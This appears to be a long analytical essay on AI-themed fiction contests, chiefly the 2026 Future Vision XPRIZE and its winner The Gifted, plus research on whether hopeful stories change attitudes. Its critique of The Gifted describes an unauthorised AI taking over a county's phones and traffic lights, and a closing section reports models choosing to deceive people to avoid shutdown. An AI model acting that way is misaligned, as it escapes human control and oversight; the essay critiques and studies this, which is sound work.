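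The winning stories will appear in an MIT Press anthology that Emrys and Lichfield are editing. Two stories of at most 6,000 words each would fill only about 40 pages, so the book will need more stories. The anthology gives the winners a much better chance of finding readers than the unproduced Blue Sky scripts had.

### A story in place of a timeline

The longest story allowed for the Protopian Prize was about as long as all the stories and answers in a full 2022 entry. A short story writer can focus on one set of people and one problem, while the 2022 entrants had to cover everything from life expectancy to arms races in the same number of words.

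Suppose a story is set in a city that owns its own AI. One night the AI starts giving a hospital bad advice, and a nurse has to get somebody to switch it off. Readers will find out who has the authority to do this, whether that person answers the phone, and what the hospital does without the AI until morning. A 250-word answer about safety would probably have left all of that out. But readers of the story may never learn how the city paid for its computers, because the nurse has no reason to think about that during the emergency.

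Both categories required "actionable steps" towards the future in the story, and Metagov planned to choose readings that showed how people had got there from 2026. In 2022 the timeline held most of the history, so the stories could describe a day in somebody's life. Writers for the Protopian Prize had to fit both into the story. A character can remember a referendum or complain about an old law, but each explanation slows the story down. With novelists as judges, a gripping story with a thin explanation might well beat a duller one with a better plan.

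A story by itself is also harder to check. Without Wood's timeline, for example, readers would have believed what Angela said about artificial wombs. A short story is therefore better at persuading people that a future is possible, but it gives them less help in finding out whether that's true.

The Protopian Prize didn't accept AI-written stories, which suits its category about AI that serves human creativity, while Existential Hope allowed AI tools. By 2026 a model could fill in the whole course worksheet in minutes, including the self-criticism, and its answers would fit together well. The judges might still receive a good world, but an entrant who had a model do this would miss the main benefit of worldbuilding, which is having to notice where parts of the world conflict and then think of a solution.

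### Contests without a required happy ending

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, is planning a fiction competition about plausible near-term futures shaped by advanced AI. It hasn't asked for the futures to be good. The center says on its page *Express interest for our upcoming fiction competition* that it is considering up to $25,000 in prizes and might publish promising entries on AI Frontiers, a platform it created. The competition doesn't appear to have opened yet.

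A similar contest, GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, opened in August 2026 with $100,000 in prizes for fiction or non-fiction of 1,000 to 5,000 words. (GPUs are the chips that run most advanced AI.) Entrants must imagine that the best AI stops getting much cleverer on 1 September 2026 but keeps getting cheaper, until by about 2040 everyone on Earth can use it all the time. They can decide that this leads to patient tutors for every child, constant surveillance, or both. The novelist Neal Stephenson is one of the three judges, and the organisers plan to announce the winners in December. They permit AI-written text but discourage it, warning that its flaws become especially obvious when someone reads many examples together.

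Letting entrants choose how things turn out makes it easier for them to be honest. Unlike Vassar, they don't have to write about a world they consider contrived. The organisers could also count how many of the worlds turn out well, which would have been pointless in 2022. The count would still be a poor forecast, because disasters are easier to write about and writers know that judges get bored.

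In GPU World, AI's abilities stay fixed while the number of people who can use it grows. This premise is less realistic than it looks, since developers are still improving their models. But it varies one thing at a time, as one of the 2022 organisers had wanted.

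## The Future Vision XPRIZE for optimistic films

The largest contest of 2026 was the Future Vision XPRIZE, which Peter Diamandis launched on 9 March with $3.5 million in prizes for optimistic science fiction films. Most of the money was for turning the winner's three-minute trailer into a full-length film. Diamandis founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which usually rewards technical feats, such as the private spaceflight that won its first $10 million prize in 2004. According to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, the foundation had never used its method for storytelling before.

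Diamandis gave much the same reason as the Future of Life Institute had in 2022. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* that he was tired of films like *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, and that he challenged the reporter to name one positive film about technology. His own example of what he wanted, *Star Trek*, largely answers that challenge, since the series includes more than a dozen films.

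The prize launched just after the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people. Block's chief executive had cited what AI tools could do as a reason for the layoffs. Diamandis thought growing fear of technology made a positive example more necessary.

### Three minutes and twelve pages

Anyone in the world could enter by submitting a trailer or short film of up to three minutes by 15 August. Entrants also wrote a treatment (a prose outline of a film) of up to 12 pages. They could use live action, animation, AI or a mixture. Diamandis told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he didn't want an AI to write and make a film "without a human in the loop", but that a person with a vision could use as much AI as they liked.

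According to *Future Vision XPRIZE*, an innovation blog post by Kelley and Inteligencia, the brief called for technology that solves problems, people who thrive rather than merely survive, a future worth building, and a story that moves its audience. *Sci-Fi film competition*, a listing on the student internship site Internshala, paraphrases the guidelines as allowing villains and real human costs, provided that humanity works things out in the end.

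This is a sensible brief for a film, but it didn't require entrants to explain how the world had got from 2026 to the happy future, or how people had kept AI under control. The 2022 contest had several prompts on those subjects. The organisers could easily have asked for a 250-word answer on AI safety, which would take up about half a page of a 12-page treatment.

The crowdfunding company Republic says on its page for prospective investors in the winning film that over 25,000 filmmakers entered. Most of them must have registered without submitting anything, because the organisers counted just over 2,500 submissions. XPRIZE, Google and Range Media Partners, a Hollywood talent and production company, chose the best 50. Kelley and Inteligencia credit AI with making so many entries possible, since a small team can now produce a professional-looking trailer without a studio's budget.

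AI was only one of the 50 films' 13 themes, which also included oceans, longevity and first contact with aliens. In *Provenance*, by Chris Winterton, people in 2160 inherit their ancestors' memories through craft, and a young ceramicist begins to inherit one that she can't hold. Felix Roumagnac's *Somewhere Past Midnight* is about two teenagers who meet inside on-demand lucid dreams. In *Rock Rider*, by Christof Vonbank, a space trucker hauling a town-sized asteroid to Earth finds a stowaway with proof that humans are not alone.

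The public could watch all 50 films and vote. Voters saw two films at a time, with the question "Which future do you prefer?" Hardly anybody will have judged all 1,225 possible pairs, but choosing between two films is much easier than ranking 50 from best to worst. Voters may not have answered the question, though, since somebody might vote for a trailer because it made them cry, even if they would hate to live in the future it showed.

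Entrants also gave Range exclusive rights in their film from submission until the organisers announced the winner, and could not offer the idea to other studios during that time. Anyone who entered at the start had to keep a script idea off the market for about six months, in return for a one in 50 chance of reaching the public vote.

### The prizes and the judges

| Prize | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
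| Production money for the winning film | 1 | $2.5 million |
| Cash for the winner, to develop the screenplay | 1 | $100,000 |
| Runners-up | 4 | $100,000 each |
| Top ten | 10 | $10,000 each |
| Audience award | 5 | $50,000, $30,000, $10,000 and two of $5,000 |

These come to $3.2 million. At the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the organisers had yet to reveal another $500,000 in prizes. The top-ten and audience prizes account for only $200,000 of that. The remaining $300,000 may have gone to smaller awards, or the organisers may have rounded up.

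The production money is the most original part of the contest because it gives the winner a much better chance of reaching the screen than the Blue Sky scripts had.

In August XPRIZE (2026) named four judges: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, the Google vice president Mira Lane, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026), which relays the organisers' announcement of the winner, lists a fifth, John Zissimos of the software company Salesforce. Google and Salesforce sponsored the prize, and XPRIZE had thanked Roddenberry for supporting it, so three of the five judges had a connection to its funders.

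The final took place in Los Angeles on 25 September at Moonshots LIVE, an event for about 1,500 people. Diamandis hosted it but didn't judge. *The Gifted* won and also came first in the public vote. The four runners-up were *Nobody Dies on Mars*, *Thorne Protocol*, *Senti* and *Slingshot*.

### A mother in every phone

Jeffrey Thomas, who works as Jeff Synthesized, made *The Gifted* alone, using AI. In the film, an 11-year-old genius loses his mother and tries to bring her back by building a program and feeding it her emails, texts and voicemails. It works, and she turns up in every phone in the county. She first looks after her son, then quietly starts looking after everyone else.

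In the synopsis of Republic's *The Gifted*, for example, a woman is dying on Route 9 during the worst storm in 40 years, and the nearest ambulance is 40 minutes away. Thirteen strangers get a text from an unknown number, and every traffic light on the road turns green. The government decides that the mother is the greatest threat it has ever faced and comes after her and anyone who helps her.

Google describes the film in gentler terms. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a news summary of Google's announcement, doesn't mention the government and says the film shows that technology's greatest promise lies in empathy and human connection.

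It's easy to see why the film won. It has a child, a loss and a deadline, and the AI gets ordinary people to help one another instead of doing everything for them. A viewer can follow it without knowing anything about AI, and it can be explained more quickly than any of the 2022 worlds.

The film seems to treat its AI as safe because it is somebody's mother, which is a weak answer to the problem of making AI safe. A program trained on her messages would learn how she wrote to people she knew. That is poor evidence of how she or the program would behave with access to every phone in the county, since she never had that kind of power while she was alive. The AI might also be acting kindly only until nobody can stop it, like the AIs that Yass feared in *To Light*, and the people on Route 9 would have no way of telling.

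The story also depends on which parent the boy lost. If an 11-year-old can build such a program at home, other people can too, and some of them will do it for worse relatives, such as a father who was a violent criminal. A world like this would need rules about who may release an AI into the phone network, and the government in the film would be the obvious body to enforce them.

Apparently nobody controls the program. The boy built it but doesn't seem to direct it, and neither the people whose phones it occupies nor whoever runs the traffic lights gave it permission. In real life, experts would call this a serious loss-of-control incident, even if it had saved a life. The government's alarm is a reasonable reaction to software that has taken over a county's phones and traffic lights, but the synopsis presents that alarm as the villain's mistake.

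The county could have most of the benefit without the danger. When somebody has a cardiac arrest, apps already alert nearby volunteers who have signed up to help. An AI that did this better, with the county's permission and an off switch, would be worth hoping for, though it would make a less exciting film.

The synopsis also leaves out companies. An AI in every phone in a county would most likely belong to Google or Apple, and people would want to know what it did with their messages and whether it was as loyal as the assistant Aguirre had imagined. *The Gifted* avoids these questions by having the software written by a grieving child with no apparent commercial motive.

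A trailer can't cover everything, and the feature may do better. Republic describes the story as an early draft that could change. The government's pursuit would be a good chance for a sensible character to argue for switching the mother off, and for the boy to find out whether he could do it. A film that took this argument seriously could still end happily.

### A grant or an investment

Reports differ on what Thomas won. Moonshots LIVE's *An invitation from befores & afters* promises a "$2.5M grant" to make the film, and the highlights at the top of Republic's page also call the prize a grant. Mega reports an equity investment, meaning money in exchange for a share of the film's earnings.

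The $2.5 million is an equity investment. According to the fine print on Republic's page, the contest's published rules make it equity, and the film's company expects to receive it as capital "rather than as a grant". The fine print is better evidence than the highlights, which are advertising, because it's part of a legal disclosure to people who are being asked for money.

The difference matters because the public can invest up to $1 million in the film, with a minimum of $100 each. After distribution costs, fees and debts, everyone who put in capital gets back 120% of it, in proportion to what they contributed. They then split any further profit equally with the producers.

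Suppose the public invests the full $1 million, nobody else contributes, and the film has $6.2 million left after those costs. With the prize counted as capital, the contributors have put in $3.5 million. They get $4.2 million back first, then half of the remaining $2 million. Someone who invested $1,000 ends up with about $1,490. If the prize were a true grant, the public would be the only contributors. They would get the first $1.2 million and half of the remaining $5 million, and the same person would end up with $3,700.

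It isn't clear who would collect the prize money's share, about $3.7 million in this example. Moonshots LIVE invited the public to invest "alongside us", which suggests the organisers see themselves as investors. If so, they would get their money back with a profit from a successful film, and could perhaps use it for another contest. If the film fails, Thomas doesn't appear to owe anybody the $2.5 million.

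Thomas can freely spend much less prize money than the headlines suggest. He gets $100,000 to develop the screenplay and $50,000 from the audience award. He was also expected to own 90% of the film's company and run it, though the holder of the other 10% could veto any single commitment above $100,000, new debt, or a sale of the film.

At the start of December 2026, Republic showed $505,994 raised for the film from 318 investors, an average of about $1,600 each, with the offer due to close on 31 December. Nobody appears to have announced a cast, distributor or filming date. Even with the full $1 million from the public, the budget would be $3.5 million, which is small for a science fiction feature, although AI may make the effects cheaper.

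There is no guarantee that anyone will make the film. Before the final, the film's company warned investors that Range had promised only to negotiate in good faith, under an agreement due to expire around the end of September. Google has since said it is working with Range to bring the story to cinemas. Thomas gets the rights back if production hasn't begun within three years of his handing them over, and the public investors would then get nothing.

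### Who paid for the optimism

Google was the contest's "creative technology partner". It suggested that entrants use tools like Google Flow, its AI film-making software, and promised the winner creative and production support. The winning trailer, which one man made with AI, beat more than 2,500 others. That makes it a good advertisement for AI film-making tools, whichever ones he used.

Under the rules, Google becomes a producing partner on the feature after the contest, with a company credit on screen and up to three executive producer credits for people it chooses. It can also negotiate a fee and a share of the earnings. The Build with Gemini XPRIZE, a $2 million contest named after Google's AI model, was decided at the same event in Los Angeles. XPRIZE (2026) reported that the winner built an AI business in 90 days.

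Google had paid for stories about AI before. In 2025, Google and Range started AI on Screen, which commissions short films about people's relationship with AI and may develop some into features. The first two were *Sweetwater*, in which a man visits his childhood home and finds a hologram of his dead mother, and *Lucid*, about a couple who use a device to share a dream. *The Gifted* and *Somewhere Past Midnight* have rather similar premises. The similarity could easily be coincidence, since writers have long imagined machines that bring back the dead.

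Most of the other backers also benefit when people welcome new technology. Cathie Wood runs ARK Invest, which manages about $30 billion in funds that focus on AI, robotics and similar fields. ARK may receive a share of the film's revenue in return for promoting it. Ben Horowitz co-founded one of the largest venture capital firms. Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, which sells AI to businesses and provided the contest's online meeting place through Slack. Jed McCaleb, the main donor, chairs a space company.

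None of this shows that the sponsors chose the story. An investor in AI might like a film in which the government is wrong to fear it, but the public also liked the film and ranked it first. The sponsors had more influence earlier, when they paid for a contest about technology that solves problems and Google helped cut 2,500 entries to 50. An entry in which people thrive because they decided not to build some kind of AI would have been less likely to succeed, although it could be just as hopeful. The Future of Life Institute also used its contests to promote a cause, but it wasn't selling AI.

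XPRIZE acknowledged concerns about the judging process and the content of some videos in an undated update to its launch announcement. It had removed videos inconsistent with its values from its YouTube playlist, but it didn't describe them. It said that a partner was managing the review, that it had not been directly involved in judging so far, and that it would take an active part in the final stages. Outsiders can't tell how serious this was without knowing what was in the videos. But XPRIZE had put its name on the contest, and it should have been involved in the judging before people complained.

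Mega raises a broader worry about authorship and what will be left for human film-makers as AI tools spread. The contest addressed this by letting everyone compete on the same terms. That helps someone like Thomas, who could never have paid for a crew, but it does less for the people who work on film crews.

The organisers defend the project mainly by arguing that the future usually appears first in stories. Moonshots LIVE cites the submarine, the video call and the trip to the moon, and XPRIZE adds the handheld communicators in *Star Trek*. The list leaves out the inventions in science fiction that nobody ever built, so it can't show how often stories lead to technology. The examples are also almost all machines, and an engineer who sees a communicator on television knows roughly what to make. *The Gifted* can show engineers that an AI should care about people, but developers already want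 that, and the hard part is finding out how to do it.

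## Whether hopeful stories change attitudes towards AI

The contests' organisers believe that dark fiction makes people fatalistic and that hopeful, detailed stories move them to act. For that to happen, people have to see a story, it has to change what they believe or feel, the change has to last, and they have to act differently as a result. Each step reduces the number of people affected. In a hypothetical example, a million people watch a film and a tenth of them change their minds. If the change lasts a month for a quarter of those people, and a tenth of that quarter act on it, the film has led 2,500 people to act.

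No contest appears to have measured its effect on an audience, and no known trial compares hopeful stories about advanced AI with dark ones. There are a few experiments on AI and robots, and rather more on climate fiction, whose writers also debate whether to use hope or fear.

### Who sees the story

Unlike experimenters, who can pay people to read a story, contest organisers have to find willing readers. The literature scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 readers of 19 climate novels, and reports in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* that people who read climate fiction tend to be younger, more liberal and already more worried about the climate than people who don't. Sceptics rarely pick up the books, because they can see from the back cover what the books are about. One exception was *The Water Knife*, a violent thriller about drought in the American Southwest, which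 seemed to attract more conservatives and moderates.

A world that takes 6,000 words to explain AI governance probably has the same problem. *The Gifted* could do much better if somebody makes the full film, because a story about a boy who misses his mother will appeal to people with no interest in AI.

### What people believe and feel afterwards

Dark writing about AI can change opinions quickly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The answers on AI's social effect were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't, which measures the strength of the evidence for a shift, not the size of the shift. Readers' views on whether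 AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive.

This part of the experiment surveyed the same people before and after they read the articles, with no comparison group. The safety-testing questions also changed between the two surveys, which could explain some of the difference. The articles were non-fiction, and nobody checked the readers' opinions again later. Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't show fatalism, because a person who thinks AI is bad for society may be more willing to campaign about it.

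The best experiment on stories about a friendly machine is older and smaller. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, a film about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his service robot, and showed 27 others a film about journalists and the inventor of a time machine. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. Those with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later. But the researchers assigned only the films at random, so the links between a clearer idea, feeling connected and willingness to buy or use a robot are correlations. Wanting to buy a robot is also quite different from wanting to steer AI towards a good future, so the result would be more welcome to a sponsor that sells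 AI than to a charity that worries about it.

*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that the effect of these representations is complex and depends heavily on context.

Climate researchers have tested hope against fear more directly. In *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction*, Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment with 2,268 people in India and the US. It used Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, according to Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025). The team expected a mixture of hope and fear to work better than purely dark or purely hopeful fiction, but it didn't. Among Americans, the dark version did more than the mixture to make readers intend to act. Among Indians, the mixture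 had an indirect effect through the hope and fear it aroused. In an earlier outline of the research, *The impact of Dystopian and Utopian Climate Fiction on Emotions and Attitudes*, Malecki had predicted that both dark fiction and purely hopeful fiction would make people less willing to act. The prediction about dark fiction is also the contest organisers' premise.

In *Hope or fear?*, 142 children listened to either hopeful or fearful passages from a novel about a polar bear. Their attitudes to climate change stayed the same, and their intentions to act on it fell slightly in both groups.

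The most detailed results on a hopeful story come from Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado (2024), in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*. They randomly divided 1,085 British adults into five groups. Three groups got the same story, one as text, one as audio and one as animation, about a man called George who has a vegan lunch and signs a petition for his employer to cut its emissions. A fourth group read a story about George with no environmental content, and the fifth read about climate science, including what people could do to help.

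| Compared with the unrelated story | Support for climate policy | Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful story as text | No difference | No clear difference |
| Hopeful story as animation | No clear difference | Up 0.52 standard deviations |
| Climate science as text | Up 0.21 standard deviations | No increase |

(A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. A rise of 0.2 is usually called small, and 0.5 medium.)

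Reading the science made people far sadder and guiltier, but only the science increased support for policy. The animation made viewers hopeful without changing what they wanted the government to do. This is awkward for the contests, because their films might also raise hope without changing people's politics. The result does support XPRIZE's choice of film over text, at least for producing hope.

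Stories may change attitudes towards AI more easily than attitudes towards climate change if people have weaker opinions about AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a tool that uses generative AI to help people imagine a distant policy risk as close to them. The tool made the risk feel closer, but its effect on attitudes was less reliable. Feeling closer to the risk was associated with a larger difference in attitudes towards satellites than towards science funding, which gets about 30 times as much news coverage. One possible reason is that people had already made up their minds about science funding. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI and it is constantly in the news, so it may be getting harder for a single story to change opinions about it.

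*The As-If Machine* also suggests that an AI co-writer may help more by giving people enough structure to imagine an episode themselves than by producing a complete narrative. If the same is true of worldbuilding, a contest may affect its entrants more than its readers.

### How long the change lasts

Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues ran the first experiment on readers of climate fiction, with 1,671 Americans. Some read a dystopian story about drought, some read a realistic one about climate denial, and a control group read a David Foster Wallace story. Both climate stories made readers more worried and more likely to expect droughts, poverty and refugees. The effects were small to medium, and after a month they were no longer statistically significant, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*.

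The effects of television may last a little longer. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, a randomised trial with 1,014 people, tested a climate episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary*. Viewers' beliefs and attitudes shifted in the expected direction. The shifts then faded, but many were still detectable seven to ten days later. The trial ended there, so it can't show whether they would have lasted a month.

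Schneider-Mayerson argues that novels and repeated exposure should have stronger effects than one short story. This is plausible, and would explain how *Star Trek* could influence people who watched it for years. But a contest usually gets only one brief period of attention, and few people will have read a winning world twice or gone on to read the other 143 worlds.

### What people do

The strongest evidence that a hopeful story can change behaviour comes from an experiment in *The narrative of policy change*. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) recruited about 6,000 Americans who already accepted that humans cause climate change. Some watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history. Others watched the same video followed by a five-minute cartoon about Annie, whose dog dies of heatstroke. She helps to organise a march, thousands of people come, and the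 government eventually passes a climate law.

The story strengthened people's belief that governments respond to citizens (by 0.5 standard deviations). It increased donations to climate lobbying groups by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look for information about marches near them. It had no detectable effect on efforts to email Congress. The effects were still strong one to four days later, when the researchers surveyed the same people under another researcher's name so that nobody would give answers just to please the team.

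Annie's story is hopeful, but it starts with a death, made viewers sadder and angrier as well as more hopeful, and spends most of its time on something an ordinary person could copy. Many of the contests' stories instead show life after the problem has gone away. A viewer of *The Gifted* may leave the cinema feeling better about AI without knowing what to do about it. This evidence suggests that a film about the campaign for an AI treaty would be more likely to get people to act than one about the pleasant world that followed. The 2022 entrants' timelines contained material for such a film, and the Protopian Prize at least asked for practical steps.

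The experiment also supports Czynski's warning about learning from fiction. News of the real law raised people's belief in citizen power by only 0.07 standard deviations, about a seventh of the increase from the invented march. Marches may well work, but the viewers had no new evidence that they do. A film could just as easily persuade people that a bad plan for AI would work.

Other results on behaviour are weaker. In the experiment by Shreedhar and colleagues, people who saw George's story as a cartoon gave an environmental charity 47p of a possible £1, against 39p in the control group. The overall test across the story formats was only marginally significant, and the text and audio versions made no clear difference. A much larger experiment, on 59,000 people in 63 countries, tested climate messages rather than fiction. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what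 motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that it produced small changes in belief and policy support but no increase in tree planting.

These findings apply only partly to AI. They are decent evidence that a short film can change feelings, that the effect of a single story fades, and that people act more readily when they see how. They are weaker evidence of which way people would act. Someone worried about the climate can donate to a climate charity, and everyone in the experiment understands what that donation supports. A hopeful film about AI might inspire one viewer to donate to a safety campaign and another to buy an AI subscription.

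Contest organisers could test whether hopeful stories change attitudes towards AI. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating future technologies, assigning people to different versions of the future, and measuring their attitudes and behaviour. XPRIZE had 50 films of three minutes or less, short enough for an online experiment. It could have shown hopeful films to some people, frightening ones to others and an unrelated one to the rest, then offered everyone a small sum to keep or donate and contacted them again after a month. Page and colleagues made their cartoon for about $11,000, less than a three-hundredth of XPRIZE's prize fund.

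### Vivid dangers and small probabilities

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute argued for presenting hopeful worlds alongside its warnings, basing its argument on what psychologists call probability neglect. When a danger is vivid, people react to the possibility of harm, however unlikely it is, and a promise to reduce the risk doesn't win them over.

The results from Hou and colleagues fit this argument. Their readers turned against AI and also lost confidence in safety testing, so a promise of better testing might not have reassured them. But they may instead have learned about risks they hadn't known of, which would be a sensible reason to change their minds. To test for probability neglect, researchers would have to vary the probability. They could tell some readers that a disaster has a 1% chance and others that it has a 20% chance, then describe it vividly to half of each group and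 drily to the other half. If the institute is right, the probability should make little difference to how alarmed readers are by the vivid description, and much more difference with the dry one. None of the experiments above did this, so the argument remains plausible but unproven.

If the argument is right, it should apply to hope too. People buy lottery tickets because they can picture winning. A vivid story about a world where a free pill prevents most diseases could make readers forget that its author might give that world a few per cent chance, and they might then accept more risk than they should. Pairing a frightening story with a hopeful one wouldn't necessarily lead to a balanced judgement, because readers could neglect both probabilities.

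### Stories as training data

Stories about AI may also affect how AI itself behaves, because developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models with different amounts of text about AI, then gave them thousands of multiple-choice questions in which an AI could behave well or, for example, deceive people to avoid a shutdown. An ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time. When documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training text, this fell to 9%. Removing most text about AI lowered it only to 31%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The benefit of the good examples largely remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the bad option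 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. These were small models answering simple questions, so the result may not hold for the most capable systems.

Hopeful stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, worked much less well than documents about an AI making the right choice when a lot was at stake. The researchers suspect this is because novels spend too many words on scenery and plot. The 2022 contest's stated goals didn't include improving AI models in this way, and none of the later contests seems to have adopted the aim. It would need a different kind of contest anyway, because the stories and answers from all 144 entries in 2022 would come to fewer than 900,000 words, and the smallest batch of documents that worked in the experiment was more than 400 times as long.
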